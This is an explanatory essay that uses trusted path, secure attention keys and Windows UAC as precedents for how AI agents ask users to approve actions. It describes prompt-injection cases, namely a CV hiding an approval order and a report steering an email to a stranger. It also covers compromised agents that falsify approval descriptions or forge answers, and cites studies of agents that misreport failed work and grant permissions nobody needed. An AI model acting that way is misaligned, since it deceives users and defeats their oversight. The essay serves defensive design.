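# Trusted path, secure attention keys and clickjacking as precedents for AI agent approval prompts

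## Agents that ask permission, and how consent can be faked

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Before taking an action with consequences, many agents ask a person to allow or refuse it. This request is called an approval prompt, and in many products it is the person's main chance to control what the agent does. Operating systems and web browsers have asked people similar questions for decades, such as whether a program may change their settings or a site may use their camera. For about as long, other software has faked those questions, covered them up or answered them itself. The defences that system designers built in response are the precedents for agents.

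### What an agent does, and when it stops to ask

The model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured message with the name of a tool and the values to use, and ordinary software around the model runs the call and returns the result as text. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, calls a tool, reads the result, updates its memory and repeats until it reaches the goal. The model chooses each call as it goes, so nobody writes the sequence beforehand. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, calls its tools "model-controlled" for this reason. Its specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call and that the program show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. It leaves how to ask the user to whoever builds the application.

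Agents usually need permission to change things but not to read them. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system in which agents help scientists run computing jobs, an agent can read logs and documentation and edit files inside the user's own project without asking. It must get approval before submitting a job or writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. The home directory rule exists because the agent's own configuration file is stored there, and an unnoticed change to that file could alter which actions require approval.

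Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that rules can't settle all permissions in advance because people's instructions are too loose. Whether "delete all the temporary files" is safe, for example, depends on how the user works with that project, which often only the user knows. Of the 21 production agent systems they examined as of April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running. Since then, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has announced that, on most plans, the company's coding agent would send its calls to an automated checker by default and return to manual prompts only when the checker keeps blocking them. As a result, people will probably see fewer prompts, and a larger share of them will be about something risky.

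### Text that steers the agent

An agent reads text that its user did not write, and some of it may be meant to give the agent orders. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. Such text is called injected content, and the technique is called prompt injection.

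The SQL injection of the title is an older attack on databases, in which something an attacker types into a form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent it reliably because databases treat commands and data differently, and software can keep the two separate. A language model has no such separation, and predicts the next piece of text from all of its input, including both the user's request and the stranger's CV. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent has. An approval prompt is one of the remaining safeguards in that case, so it matters a great deal whether the hostile text can affect the approval prompt too.

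### The weekly report

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the weekly report to a manager, a task similar to one used in the experiments in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026). The agent finds the file, drafts a line or two and writes a call to the email tool with a recipient, subject, text and attachment. Before the email is sent, a box appears with the question "Send the report to the manager?" and the user clicks Allow.

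For that click to mean what the user thinks it means, the operating system must deliver it to the right window, and some program must draw the box, wait for the answer, and then send that email and no other. Much of the other software on the machine, such as a spreadsheet program, can fail without affecting this. The parts that must work make up the trusted computing base. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, defines it as all the protection mechanisms in a system, hardware and software together, that enforce its security policy. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines it more plainly as the small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from the much larger amount that can misbehave without harming security. "Trusted" here means that security depends on these parts, not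 that they have proved reliable, which is a reason to keep them few.

On a cautious view, the agent itself should be treated as untrusted. *Kairos* (2026), a design for confining agents, treats the host computer, the layer that isolates the agent, and a monitor that checks the agent's attempted actions on the outside world as trusted. It treats the agent and its model as untrusted, and allows for an agent that actively misleads the monitor about an action's purpose. If the boundary is there, a prompt that the agent draws or writes comes from the untrusted side.

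Lampson and colleagues also observe that there is no direct path from a person to a program, only channels made of keystrokes, wires and ports. The software guarding the mail account receives an event meaning that Allow was clicked, and has to infer who clicked. The user likewise has only pixels from which to judge which program displayed the prompt. The classical remedy is a trusted path, a direct connection between a person and the trusted computing base that other software cannot imitate or alter.

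### Six failures

Consent to the weekly email can go wrong in six ways.

- *Fake prompt*: the request is not genuine. A web page shows a copy of the "send the report?" box with a space for the mail password, and the user gives the password to the owner of the page.
- *Misdirected click*: the prompt is genuine, but the user does not know what is being clicked. The real Allow button lies beneath what looks like the button for closing an advertisement, and the user sends the email while trying to get rid of the advertisement.
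- *Forged answer*: software answers for the user. The box appears and some program presses Allow before the user has looked up.
- *False description*: the prompt is genuine, but its text is untrue. It names the manager as the only recipient, and a blind copy goes to a stranger.
- *Substituted action*: something else runs after approval. The user allows the report to go out, and the email that leaves has the salary list attached.
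- *Uninformed consent*: everything on the screen is true and the user approves without reading or understanding it. The stranger's address is there in the box, which happens to be the fortieth box of the day.

Distinguishing these problems matters because a fix for one may do nothing for another. For example, a prompt that no other window can cover can still contain a lie.

Fake prompts, misdirected clicks and forged answers are old problems, but an agent can give an answer that should have come from a person even when there is no attacker. Some agents operate a phone by looking at the screen and tapping, so they can answer permission prompts that the phone's makers meant for its owner. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) studied how such agents respond to these prompts when no one is attacking them. Some of the models granted permissions that the task did not need.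 Instructing them to consider first whether the task required the permission greatly reduced those grants, but with some models it also reduced legitimate ones.

Agents differ most from earlier systems when it comes to false descriptions. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) compares agents with hardware wallets, the small devices that hold the keys to a cryptocurrency account. A hardware wallet shows the payment on its own screen, separate from the PC, which may be compromised. In many agents, the model that proposes an action also writes the description the user reads before allowing it. This is a narrated prompt, and anything that controls the model controls the description. Kodathala and colleagues tried the blind-copy email on 15 language models that stood in for the human approver. All 15 allowed the email when they read the agent's own account of it, and all 15 refused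 when they read a card that separate software had computed from the call itself. Language models are not people, and Kodathala and colleagues make no claim about how often a person would notice. But the comparison does show that the agent's account left out the one fact needed for a good decision, which an approver could not have recovered by reading more carefully.

An approval prompt can also be accurate but useless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts tend to show the command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. That consent is uninformed, though it would be unfair to blame the user's laziness. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, study requests that look harmless because the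 harm happened at an earlier step. In the weekly-report example, the recipient and file name are right, but the agent had earlier built the file from figures the user had told it to leave out.

There is fair evidence that uninformed consent is common. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most of the commands were probably fine, but the company also ran a more informative experiment. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers might have taken more care with their own projects, and Anthropic published the numbers to argue for its automated checker, but neither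 fact easily explains the decline over a session. Smaller studies had similar results. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 participants said that they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said that they use "Always Allow" to make prompts go away. Hossain and colleagues asked volunteers to judge requests that broke the user's stated rules. The volunteers approved 55% of these requests when shown a conventional short prompt, and still approved 24% with the best display the researchers could devise, which set out the relevant history and the combined effect of the steps.

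People do seem to read a question if it looks worth reading, though. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

### Who is attacking, and what they can reach

An attacker who can only inject content has the least access of any adversary. In the threat model of Hossain and colleagues, this attacker can write a document, the body of an email or a tool's response, but cannot alter the user's policy, the record of what the agent did or the gate that holds back actions. For example, an instruction in a report to send a copy to an outside address can take effect only through the model's tool calls and the text it writes.

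Weng assumes a stronger attacker, one who controls the whole agent, including its reasoning, tool calls, summaries and every character it writes to the user's terminal. The attacker may have gained control through unusually effective injected content, a poisoned add-on or a tampered model, but the defence doesn't depend on which. An agent can also mislead users without an attacker. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested nine models on 477 task variants that added some form of pressure, and found agents that reported success after a run had failed or didn't disclose limitations they knew of. This evidence is indirect because these were reports on finished work, not approval prompts, but the same kind of model writes the text in a narrated prompt. Users probably can't be relied on to notice the deception. When Li and colleagues had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had compromised, 8.6%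 noticed it.

Malicious software on the same machine can act without the model. It is an ordinary program running under the user's account, and depending on the operating system, it may be able to draw windows, produce clicks and read files. Operating system designers have mostly had this adversary in mind.

In Kodathala and colleagues' account, an agent's reach includes its memory, its tools, the chat with the user, the machine it runs on and any password or key stored there. If an agent that can run any shell command as the user is compromised, it becomes malicious software on that machine, unless something like the isolation layer in *Kairos* confines it.

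Suppose the prompt for the weekly email appears in the agent's terminal window, and trusted software fills in the recipients from the tool call. This works well against injected content, because even if the hostile line caused the model to add the stranger's address, the address appears in the prompt and a user who reads it can refuse. The prompt gives very little protection against malicious software that can produce keystrokes, because the software can press the approval key itself. A compromised agent with unrestricted use of the shell can do the same.

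If the prompt instead goes to the user's phone, with text that the agent writes, malicious software on the laptop cannot press the button. This holds only if the phone itself is clean, which Kodathala and colleagues also have to assume. But the line in last week's report can now succeed just by getting the model to leave the blind copy out of its description. The phone prompt therefore stops the stronger adversary from forging an answer but lets the weakest one falsify the description, while the prompt in the terminal prevents the false description but allows the forged answer.

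## Trusted path and the secure attention key

"Trusted path" became a formal requirement in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, the US Department of Defense (1985) standard for grading commercial computer systems that would handle classified information. People usually call it the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover. It ranks systems in seven classes, from lowest to highest: D, C1, C2, B1, B2, B3 and A1. The trusted path requirement starts at B2 and changes at B3, and that change matters for approval prompts.

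### Who may open the path

In a B2 system, the trusted path is for logging in, and only the user may start it. B3 extends it to any occasion that needs a "positive TCB-to-user connection", such as changing a session's security level, and lets the trusted computing base (TCB) start the path as well. It adds a requirement that the path be "logically isolated and unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". A1 keeps the B3 rule unchanged.

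The printed B3 clause allows "a user or the TCB" to start the trusted path. The appendix that collects the requirements has the same wording, and the glossary also names both the person and the trusted computing base. One electronic copy of the standard has a scanning error in the B3 clause, "a user of the TCB", which would allow only the user to start the path.

The difference matters because the user starts a login but not an approval request. Someone logging in knows that the system is about to ask for a password, and can first do something to make sure that they are dealing with the real system. The request to email the weekly report comes from the agent, perhaps while the user is reading something else. A path that only the user can open is of little use then, because the user doesn't know that there is anything to decide. B3 lets the system open the path too, but the user then no longer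 has their own action as evidence that the path is genuine, and has to recognise it when it appears. This is probably why the words "unmistakably distinguishable" first appear at B3.

B2 has a small gap of this kind. The trusted computing base must notify users at once when the security level of their session changes, but B2 requires a trusted path only for login. The trusted path rule would not stop another program from faking the notice.

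The glossary also requires that untrusted software be unable to imitate the mechanism. This alone doesn't make the mechanism unmistakable, because that also depends on users. A prompt with a border that no other program can draw meets this requirement, but users who never look at borders will still mistake a fake for it. Isolation is separate from both properties. A password box can be isolated, so that every keystroke goes only to the system, and still look exactly like a fake.

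The Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book, uses "trusted path" for the connection between a person and a system's security functions, and "trusted channel" for the connection between those functions and another trusted product. Cryptography can provide most of a channel's protection, since both ends are machines that can check a signature. Suppose the prompt for the weekly email goes to the user's phone over an encrypted link. The link is a trusted channel, which lets the phone verify that the request came unaltered from the right server. The user still needs a trusted path to read and answer the prompt on the phone, because encryption doesn't protect someone who is looking at the wrong app.

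### Catching the key first

Designers had login spoofing in mind, an attack in which a program imitates the login screen and the user gives it a password. Inspecting the screen more carefully doesn't protect users, because the fake can match the real screen pixel for pixel.

A secure attention key lets the user act instead of inspect. It works in four steps:

1. Trusted software claims the key while the system is starting, before any user's program can run.
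2. When the user presses the key, the kernel (the core of the operating system) recognises it before passing any input to ordinary programs.
3. The kernel hands control to a trusted process, which stops or hides whatever was on the screen.
4. The trusted process shows its own login prompt, and the user types the password there.

The kernel must receive the key press before any program does. If a fake login screen received it first, it could discard the key press and draw whatever the user expected to see next. When the kernel handles the key press first, the fake never receives it and loses control of the display, so the user doesn't have to judge whether the earlier screen was real.

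Windows NT, released in 1993, used Ctrl+Alt+Del as its secure attention key. Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon* says that Winlogon, the component that handles signing in, registers the combination at startup, before any other program can claim it. Winlogon then creates several desktops, which are separate surfaces with their own windows, and keeps one for logins and other secure dialogs. Pressing the keys switches the display to that desktop. According to Microsoft's *Responsibilities of Winlogon*, Winlogon also sets the access rules, which give the logged-on user full access to the desktop where applications run. A program running as that user can therefore draw anywhere on the application desktop, but the login prompt is on a different one. Windows later put some of its permission prompts on a secure desktop of the same kind.

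On Linux, the secure attention key kills every program that has the console open. Morton (2001), in *Linux Secure Attention Key (SAK) handling*, calls it an "undefeatable way" of killing all programs that could be posing as a login. It also kills the graphical display, which then restarts. Morton found that it could kill the programs handling the mouse and scheduled jobs too, because they were holding the console open without needing it. This is tolerable before login, when nobody has any work open. In the middle of a session, it would remove a fake approval prompt along with the document the user was editing, and possibly the agent.

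Morton also reports hearing that Linux's key is not a "true SAK" of the kind C2 systems need, though he says he doesn't know why. The Orange Book has no trusted path requirement at C2, so whoever made the complaint must have relied on another source or named the wrong class. The complaint may still be valid, because the key kills any impostor programs but something else has to display the real login prompt.

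Morton's other condition is that somebody must teach users to press the key before they log in. The key does not protect a person who sees a password box and starts typing.

### Apple's button

Apple implemented the idea in hardware and calls it secure intent. Apple added a page on it to its *Platform Security* guide in May 2021, as Daring Fireball's *‘Secure Intent’ on Apple Devices* (2021) noted. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes a physical link from a button to the Secure Enclave, a processor separate from the one that runs the operating system and apps. The user's press doesn't pass through the operating system, and Apple designed the link so that even software with control of the kernel cannot forge a press. This is stronger protection than Ctrl+Alt+Del provides, because the kernel recognises those keys.

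The button confirms Apple Pay purchases and the final step of pairing a keyboard that has a fingerprint reader with a Mac. On an iPhone with face recognition, the user double-presses the side button when prompted on screen. On devices with a fingerprint reader, the scan serves as confirmation. These are in effect approval prompts, because the system starts the exchange and a person allows or refuses one action.

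But the wire carries only the answer. Apple's promise on that page covers the press but not the words on the screen that prompt it. If software that controlled the kernel could change those words, the Secure Enclave would receive a real press from a user who had read a false description. Of the six ways consent to the weekly email can go wrong, secure intent clearly prevents the forged answer but does not by itself prevent the false description.

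### Windows makes the keys optional

Microsoft gradually relaxed the default requirement to press Ctrl+Alt+Del at logon. Windows 2000 required it by default on the server edition but not on the Professional edition, although Microsoft warned that omitting it could compromise security because only Windows responds to the combination. Microsoft's *Disable CTRL+ALT+DEL requirement for logon* describes a later default that kept the requirement for computers in a domain (an organisation's network) and dropped it for stand-alone workstations. Windows 8 then dropped it for domain computers too, according to the policy text that CloudInfra's *Enable/Disable CTRL+ALT+DEL Key Logon using Intune* reproduces.

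A table in Microsoft's *Interactive logon*, which covers Windows 10 and 11, contradicts this by saying that client computers require Ctrl+Alt+Del by default. The table is probably left over from an earlier version, because the policy text explicitly dates the change to Windows 8 and recent home PCs don't ask for the keys.

Microsoft says it made the keys optional because some people with physical impairments find it hard to press three keys at once. It also acknowledges that without them users are "susceptible to attacks that attempt to intercept their passwords". Accessibility explains why there is an option, but not why the default changed. That may have had more to do with Windows 8 being designed partly for touchscreen tablets. Security checklists still recommend requiring the keys, including one reproduced in Tenable's *Ensure 'Interactive logon: Do not require CTRL+ALT+DEL' is set to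 'Disabled'*.

Where an organisation requires Ctrl+Alt+Delete, tablets need a substitute. Microsoft's *How does Windows decide what instructions to provide for unlocking the PC?* (2022) explains that devices with the right buttons use Power and Volume Down together, while others use Power with a Windows key built into the frame. A customer had complained that supposedly identical machines were showing different instructions. This is awkward for a mechanism that relies on habit, because users who learn one sequence may need another on a different device.

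Windows also has a policy that requires a trusted path when a program asks for a Windows password after login, which is closer to an approval prompt than login is. In *Asking for clear written documentation...* (2019), the Windows engineer Raymond Chen answers a customer who wanted Microsoft to withdraw its recommendation of the policy. Microsoft's security guidelines had never recommended it, although a reader pointed out under the post that the policy's own description recommends switching it on. A draft government guideline once included the policy but soon dropped it, and Chen's colleague Aaron Margosis gave a talk demonstrating how useless it was. Chen doesn't repeat the talk's argument, but one clear weakness is that the policy only applies to programs that ask for passwords through Windows. A malicious program can draw its own password box and skip Ctrl+Alt+Del, so the protection depends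 on the user noticing that a step is missing.

### Many programs on one screen

The Orange Book was written mainly for terminals, where one program at a time had the screen. On a modern desktop, a mail client, a browser and an agent may all be visible at once, and the window system, which divides the screen among them, determines how isolated they are from one another.

X11, the traditional window system on Linux and other Unix-like systems, dates from the 1980s and was designed for programs that cooperate. In its usual configuration, any program connected to the display can read keystrokes meant for another, copy the contents of other windows and produce synthetic input. A malicious program can therefore read a prompt on the same display and press its Allow button.

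Wayland, which has replaced X11 on many Linux desktops, gives these powers to one component, the compositor. Each program draws into its own buffer, and the compositor assembles the screen. It sends keystrokes only to the program that has the focus, and programs have no general right to read each other's windows or send each other input. This provides much of the Orange Book's logical isolation, though the screen-sharing and remote-control features that individual desktops add need care. Wayland does much less to prevent imitation. A program can still draw a convincing copy of a system dialog inside its own window, and the basic protocol doesn't label the copy as coming from an application.

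Researchers had already built window systems that did both. Jonathan Shapiro and colleagues described one for EROS, an experimental secure operating system, in *Design of the EROS Trusted Window System* (2004). It kept programs apart and allowed transfers between them, such as cut and paste, only when it could trace them to something the user had done. It took fewer than 4,500 lines of code, about a tenth the size of earlier trusted window systems. A year later, Norman Feske and Christian Helmuth described Nitpicker in *A Nitpicker's Guide to a Minimal-Complexity Secure GUI*. It took about 1,500 lines and could still run ordinary X11 applications beside protected ones. Nitpicker labels windows itself, so a program cannot choose the name it appears under. Size matters because the window system is part of the trusted computing base, and a person can read 1,500 lines in a day or two, while nobody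 reads all the code in a commercial desktop.

Qubes OS, which people use daily, applies the same principle. It runs groups of applications in separate virtual machines, and a trusted part of the system draws a coloured border around every window to show which machine it belongs to. A program in the red machine can imitate a dialog from the green one, but its window will still have a red border. If an agent were confined to one of these machines, the border would show that a prompt came from the agent's side, but not whether the prompt was true. The border would also help only if the user looked at it, and in several studies people overlooked similar indicators in browsers.

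All these designs trust the operating system underneath, or at least a kernel. In *Building Verifiable Trusted Path on Commodity x86 Computers* (2012), Zongwei Zhou, Virgil Gligor and colleagues tried to avoid relying on either. They put a small hypervisor, a layer of software below the operating system, in charge of the connection between an input or display device and one program that the user trusts. While the path is open, the operating system can neither read nor alter what passes through it. The user also needs to know that the path is really there, because a compromised operating system could display a false message announcing it. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave the user a simple hand-held device, holding no secrets, that checks the state of the path and reports the result. The user has to carry and consult this extra device.

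### Whether people use it

An attention sequence protects only people who remember to use it. The best test of this is *Usability Testing a Malware-Resistant Input Mechanism* (Libonati, McCune and Reiter, 2011), which followed 85 students at the University of North Carolina as they logged in to a course web page over a semester. The students came from 28 majors; one was a computer scientist and none were engineers.

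The study tested Bumpy, a system that assumes malware controls the whole computer except for a small isolated module that receives keystrokes first. The user types @@ before a password. The module then sends the computer asterisks in place of the real characters and encrypts the password for the website. A separate device beeps and shows which site will receive it. Sixteen students used an ordinary password box for comparison, and the rest used Bumpy or one of three variants.

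For the first 15 days the page guided students through the steps, and for the next 28 they logged in without guidance. Over the following 26 days of simulated attacks, each login page had a 50% chance of being an active attack. Some attacks made the protection appear to fail, some showed the wrong destination on the device, and some displayed a password box with the attention sequence already filled in. The remaining logins counted as passive attacks, in which the malware only recorded anything the student typed without protection. In a final phase of 38 days, students who leaked part of a password also got a warning that explained the mistake. Students could win up to $150 and lost some of it for each leak.

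The table gives the average login time before the attacks began and the average share of the password that a student leaked per login.

| Design | What the user does | Login time | Passive attacks | Active attacks | Active attacks, after warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Types the sequence, checks the device | 9.2 s | 4% | 18% | 12% |
| Graphical | Double-clicks the password box, checks the device | 8.6 s | 3% | 41% | 18% |
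| No device | Types a sequence chosen for that site | 6.3 s | 12% | 43% | 29% |
| Challenge | Types the sequence and two digits from the device | 11.5 s | 6% | 25% | 4% |

An ordinary password box took 4.4 seconds and would have exposed everything typed into it to malware recording the input. The students learned the habit, and the extra steps made no significant difference to how often they logged in successfully. Of the 58 who answered the final questionnaire, 62% said they would be happy to use the system on other sites.

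Averages per login understate the risk, though, since an attacker can wait for one bad login. Measured by each student's worst login during the attack phase, the original design leaked 28% of the password to passive attacks and 33% to active ones. The design without a device leaked 71% under active attack.

The password box with the sequence already filled in is the most instructive attack, because it removes the user's reason to enter it. On average, it obtained 53% of the password from students who had no device, but only 5% from users of the original design and 6% from those who had to copy digits. These were the only significant differences between designs in the attack phase. Libonati and colleagues think the device helped because students expected a response from it and noticed when none came. An attention key should probably produce a response whose absence users would notice, such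 as a change of the whole screen.

Warnings helped most students, but some got worse, and the researchers could only guess why. Each group had only 16 to 19 students, and the "separate device" was a window on the same web page. A student who suspected an attack only had to reload the page, whereas dealing with real malware takes much more work. The students also knew that attacks might come and had money at stake, so ordinary users would probably do worse.

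A further reason for caution is that approval prompts are less suited to habit formation than logins. Logins are regular and expected, which is about as favourable as conditions get for forming a habit. An agent's requests come at irregular times and vary in importance, and people already approve most of them with little thought.

### When the fake collects only a click

An attacker can use a stolen password after the fake screen has gone, because the real system will accept it from anyone, but a click can't be reused this way. Suppose a web page shows a perfect copy of the "Send the report to the manager?" box and the user clicks Allow. The click goes to the page. If the software guarding the mail account accepts answers only from its own prompt, the page gains nothing it can use, and pressing an attention key first would not have made the email any safer.

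That conclusion depends on the guarding software being able to verify where an answer came from. If the agent draws the prompt and passes on the result, a compromised agent can report an approval that nobody gave, without having to fool the user. Having the user press a key before reading the prompt would not prevent this. Making the key press itself the approval would, as long as the press reaches the guarding software by a route that the agent can't tamper with, as it does with Apple's button. An attention key's main use for approvals would therefore be to stop the guarding software from receiving answers from the wrong program, whereas at login it protects the user's secret.

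A fake prompt can mislead the user even if it obtains no approval. A user who clicks Deny in a fake box may believe the email has been stopped when it is going out under a rule that never required a prompt, and so lose the chance to intervene. An attention key could help if it opened a trusted list of recent and pending requests, where the user would find no record of the refusal. But the user would need a reason to press it, and Libonati and colleagues concluded that many people can't tell a subtle attack from ordinary software glitches and updates.

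A fake description is more dangerous when a real request is waiting. The user reads that the report is going to the manager and presses the trusted button, which authorises a pending email to a stranger. Because the user really did press the button, making it unforgeable does not prevent this. The system also needs an equally unforgeable display that shows the request the button will answer.

A system-started prompt can have some of the security of a login if the notification is separate from the decision. Any program, including the agent, could announce that a request is waiting and ask the user to press the attention key. The announcement needs no protection, because pressing the key opens a trusted screen that shows either the real request or nothing. A false announcement wastes a few seconds of the user's time. Windows works like this when it asks people to press Ctrl+Alt+Del to sign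 in. The original Bumpy design took about five seconds longer per login than a plain password box. At forty prompts a day, that delay would add up to more than three minutes, besides the interruptions.

Users would still sometimes forget to press the key and click Allow in a fake box that didn't mention it. That click won't send the email as long as the guard accepts clicks only from the trusted screen. But if the real prompt also asks for a password or PIN, a fake one can collect it for the attacker to use on the real system later, as in login spoofing.

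## The Windows secure desktop and User Account Control

User Account Control (UAC), which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista, asks for permission before a program gets administrator rights, which would let it change almost any file or setting on the computer. By default, its prompts appear on a secure desktop, a separate screen where only trusted system processes can draw or receive input. UAC is probably the most familiar example of an approval prompt that the system starts by itself and that ordinary programs cannot tamper with.

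UAC exists because most people used to run Windows as administrators. Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich explains in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control* (2007) that programmers had come to assume their software could write anywhere, and that the setup process steered people towards administrator accounts. Any malicious program they ran then had administrator rights too. Under UAC, even administrators work with ordinary rights most of the time, and Windows prompts for approval before giving a program more rights.

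### From the request to the answer

When an administrator signs in, Windows creates two identities for the same person, one with ordinary rights and one with administrator rights, and it starts programs with the ordinary one. Suppose the user then opens an installer:

1. The installer's file declares that it needs administrator rights, or Windows recognises it as an installer. A system service holds back the launch.
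2. A trusted Windows program takes a picture of the screen and dims it.
3. That program switches the display to a desktop that only the system account can use, and paints the dimmed picture there as a background.
4. The prompt appears on top. An administrator normally gets a consent prompt, with buttons for yes and no. Someone with a standard account gets a credential prompt, which asks for an administrator's name and password.
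5. If the user agrees, the service starts the installer with administrator rights. If the user refuses, whatever tried to launch it receives an "access denied" error. The display then returns to the ordinary desktop.

The dimmed windows behind a User Account Control prompt are a screenshot of the user's desktop. Microsoft could have used the plain background of the login screen instead. Jim, a program manager at Microsoft, explains in the spring 2006 post *User Account Control Prompts on the Secure Desktop* that the designers kept the screenshot so that people would remember what they had been doing when the prompt appeared.

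UAC covers only actions that need administrator rights. An agent doesn't need those rights to email the weekly report, whether to the manager or to a stranger, or to delete the user's own documents, so UAC would not prompt for either action. It is a precedent for how to show and answer a prompt, but much less of one for deciding which agent actions should require approval.

### Painted prompts and false pointers

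Microsoft's post gave two reasons for moving the prompt, which had been an ordinary window in earlier test versions of Vista. First, a malicious program could request administrator rights and then draw over the prompt so that the request seemed to come from Windows Update. The user would then allow something different from what they had read. Second, a program could hide the real mouse pointer and show a false one elsewhere, so that a user trying to cancel would press Allow. These are two of the failures from the weekly-report example, the false description and the misdirected click.

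Switching to the secure desktop removes both dangers. On the ordinary desktop, programs can draw over one another and change the pointer because legitimate software needs to, but they can't do either on the secure desktop. Windows therefore doesn't have to work out which overlays are malicious. The switch also prevents most forged answers, because a program on the ordinary desktop can't send a click to the prompt.

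Microsoft said that it would like to give every application this protection, but that ordinary programs need to draw freely on the screen. It reserved guaranteed input and output for logins and UAC. Switching to the secure desktop also blocks everything else on the screen until the user answers the prompt. One early tester complained that the display went dark for about five seconds before each prompt, which Microsoft blamed partly on graphics drivers. Organisations can disable the secure desktop, but the prompt then returns to the ordinary desktop with both of its old weaknesses.

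### Where the words come from

Windows composes the prompt itself, from digital signatures and data about the file. A protected screen would be of little use if the requesting program could write the text on it. In Vista, the prompt for a signed program showed its icon, description and publisher. The prompt for an unsigned program showed a generic icon, the file name, the words "Unidentified Publisher" and an orange stripe. Current versions use a yellow background as the warning. In a narrated prompt, by contrast, the agent describes its own request.

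Some of the information still comes from whoever made the program. A publisher writes the description that it signs, and anyone can give an unsigned file a reassuring name. Windows can confirm that the file has that name, but not that the name accurately describes the program.

Alun Jones, a reader of the 2006 post, expected people to attribute a request to the large window they were working in when it had come from a small or invisible program. Microsoft replied that the prompt would identify the real requester by its name and icon if it was signed, and by its file name if not. Another reader objected that many legitimate programs were unsigned, so people would get used to accepting the warning. This reader argued that a signature helps establish where software came from, but that users at a prompt mainly need to know which of their installed programs made the request. One alternative was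 to let people choose a name and icon for each program when they install it, as the experimental system CapDesk did.

Even a correctly identified program may do something the user didn't expect. Russinovich points out that the prompt identified the program but didn't show what it would do once running, when it might open files, load other components and follow instructions. Users had to press a Details button to see the command line.

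This matters for agents because they often work through general-purpose programs such as a command shell. A prompt to run the shell as administrator would correctly list Microsoft as the publisher. According to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*, child processes inherit their parent's rights without a new prompt, so the programs the shell starts also run as administrator. UAC ties approval to a program, which is far too broad for an agent, because a user who approves an administrator shell so that the agent can install one package also approves whatever else the agent runs in that shell.

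### What a fake prompt can collect

Readers of the 2006 post also asked what would stop a malicious program from imitating the prompt and its dimmed background on the ordinary desktop. On 15 May Microsoft conceded in the comments that the experience was "still spoofable", but added that malware does not gain elevated rights by imitating it.

A fake consent prompt does not give a malicious program administrator rights, because a click on its Yes button never reaches the service holding back the launch. The program still has to request those rights, and Windows then shows the genuine prompt.

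The answer is weaker for password prompts, since a stolen password can be reused. David Hopwood, one of the commenters, argued that a program that knew an administrator's password could act as that administrator. Microsoft's Jonathan Schwartz replied on 22 May that Windows had blocked programs from using a password to elevate themselves, and that any remaining way of doing so would be a bug. A commenter later asked about using the password over a network, for example through file sharing.

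Russinovich's view was closer to the objectors'. He said malware could wait until a standard user needed an administrator's approval, show its own prompt instead, and use the captured password to get into the administrator's account. He advised companies to disable this kind of approval, and cautious home users to require Ctrl+Alt+Del before it. Raymond Chen's colleague later demonstrated that the Ctrl+Alt+Del policy was useless, so opinion inside Microsoft has evidently varied.

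Microsoft's current documentation describes a milder risk than Russinovich does. It accepts that a fake prompt might collect a password but maintains that the malware gains no elevated rights from the password, and that other protections limit what the malware can do. Russinovich's version seems more convincing, because the same administrator password may also work at a login screen, on a shared folder or on another computer. The documentation also says that a fake can appear only if the user has already installed malware. But a program doesn't need administrator rights to fill the screen with a picture, so UAC may never have asked the user about it. Microsoft's *User Account Control*, a reference page for the secure desktop policy, warns more bluntly that spoofed prompts can cause users to disclose their passwords.

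Asking for a password can still make sense because it slows people down. A Microsoft support post describes customers who made even administrators type one, to stop them from clicking through consent prompts automatically. The drawback is that an attacker can use a fake prompt to steal the password, whereas a fake consent prompt collects nothing worth stealing. A fingerprint or face scan avoids much of this conflict because it requires a deliberate act but doesn't let a fake prompt collect a secret that works elsewhere.

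### How people behaved, and the change in Windows 7

*Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (2010), by Sara Motiee, Kirstie Hawkey and Konstantin Beznosov, reports a laboratory study and interviews with 45 Windows users, all of whom used an administrator account. The researchers judged that 69% did not use UAC correctly, and 91% were unaware of the benefits of a low-privilege account or the risks of a high-privilege one. Participants mostly knew low-privilege accounts for restricting what they could do.

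The sample is small, but the result about accounts is hard to dismiss. Every participant had the kind of account that normally gets consent prompts, which resist imitation well and take one click to approve. The secure desktop could show these people a genuine prompt, but most didn't know enough about administrator rights to understand why it appeared.

Microsoft had meanwhile decided that Vista showed permission prompts too often. Windows 7 let selected Microsoft programs receive administrator rights without a prompt, a change that a 2009 OSNews report attributed to a large number of user complaints. However, a malicious program could sometimes misuse one of these trusted programs to gain the same rights silently.

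Google Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, described the consequences in the first of two posts from 2026. On Vista, most ways of gaining administrator rights still produced a prompt, so doing it silently was not easy. A public catalogue now lists 81 techniques for getting around UAC. Microsoft has fixed some of them, but malware regularly uses known ones, and some still work on the latest version of Windows 11. Users can set UAC to prompt every time, but few change the default.

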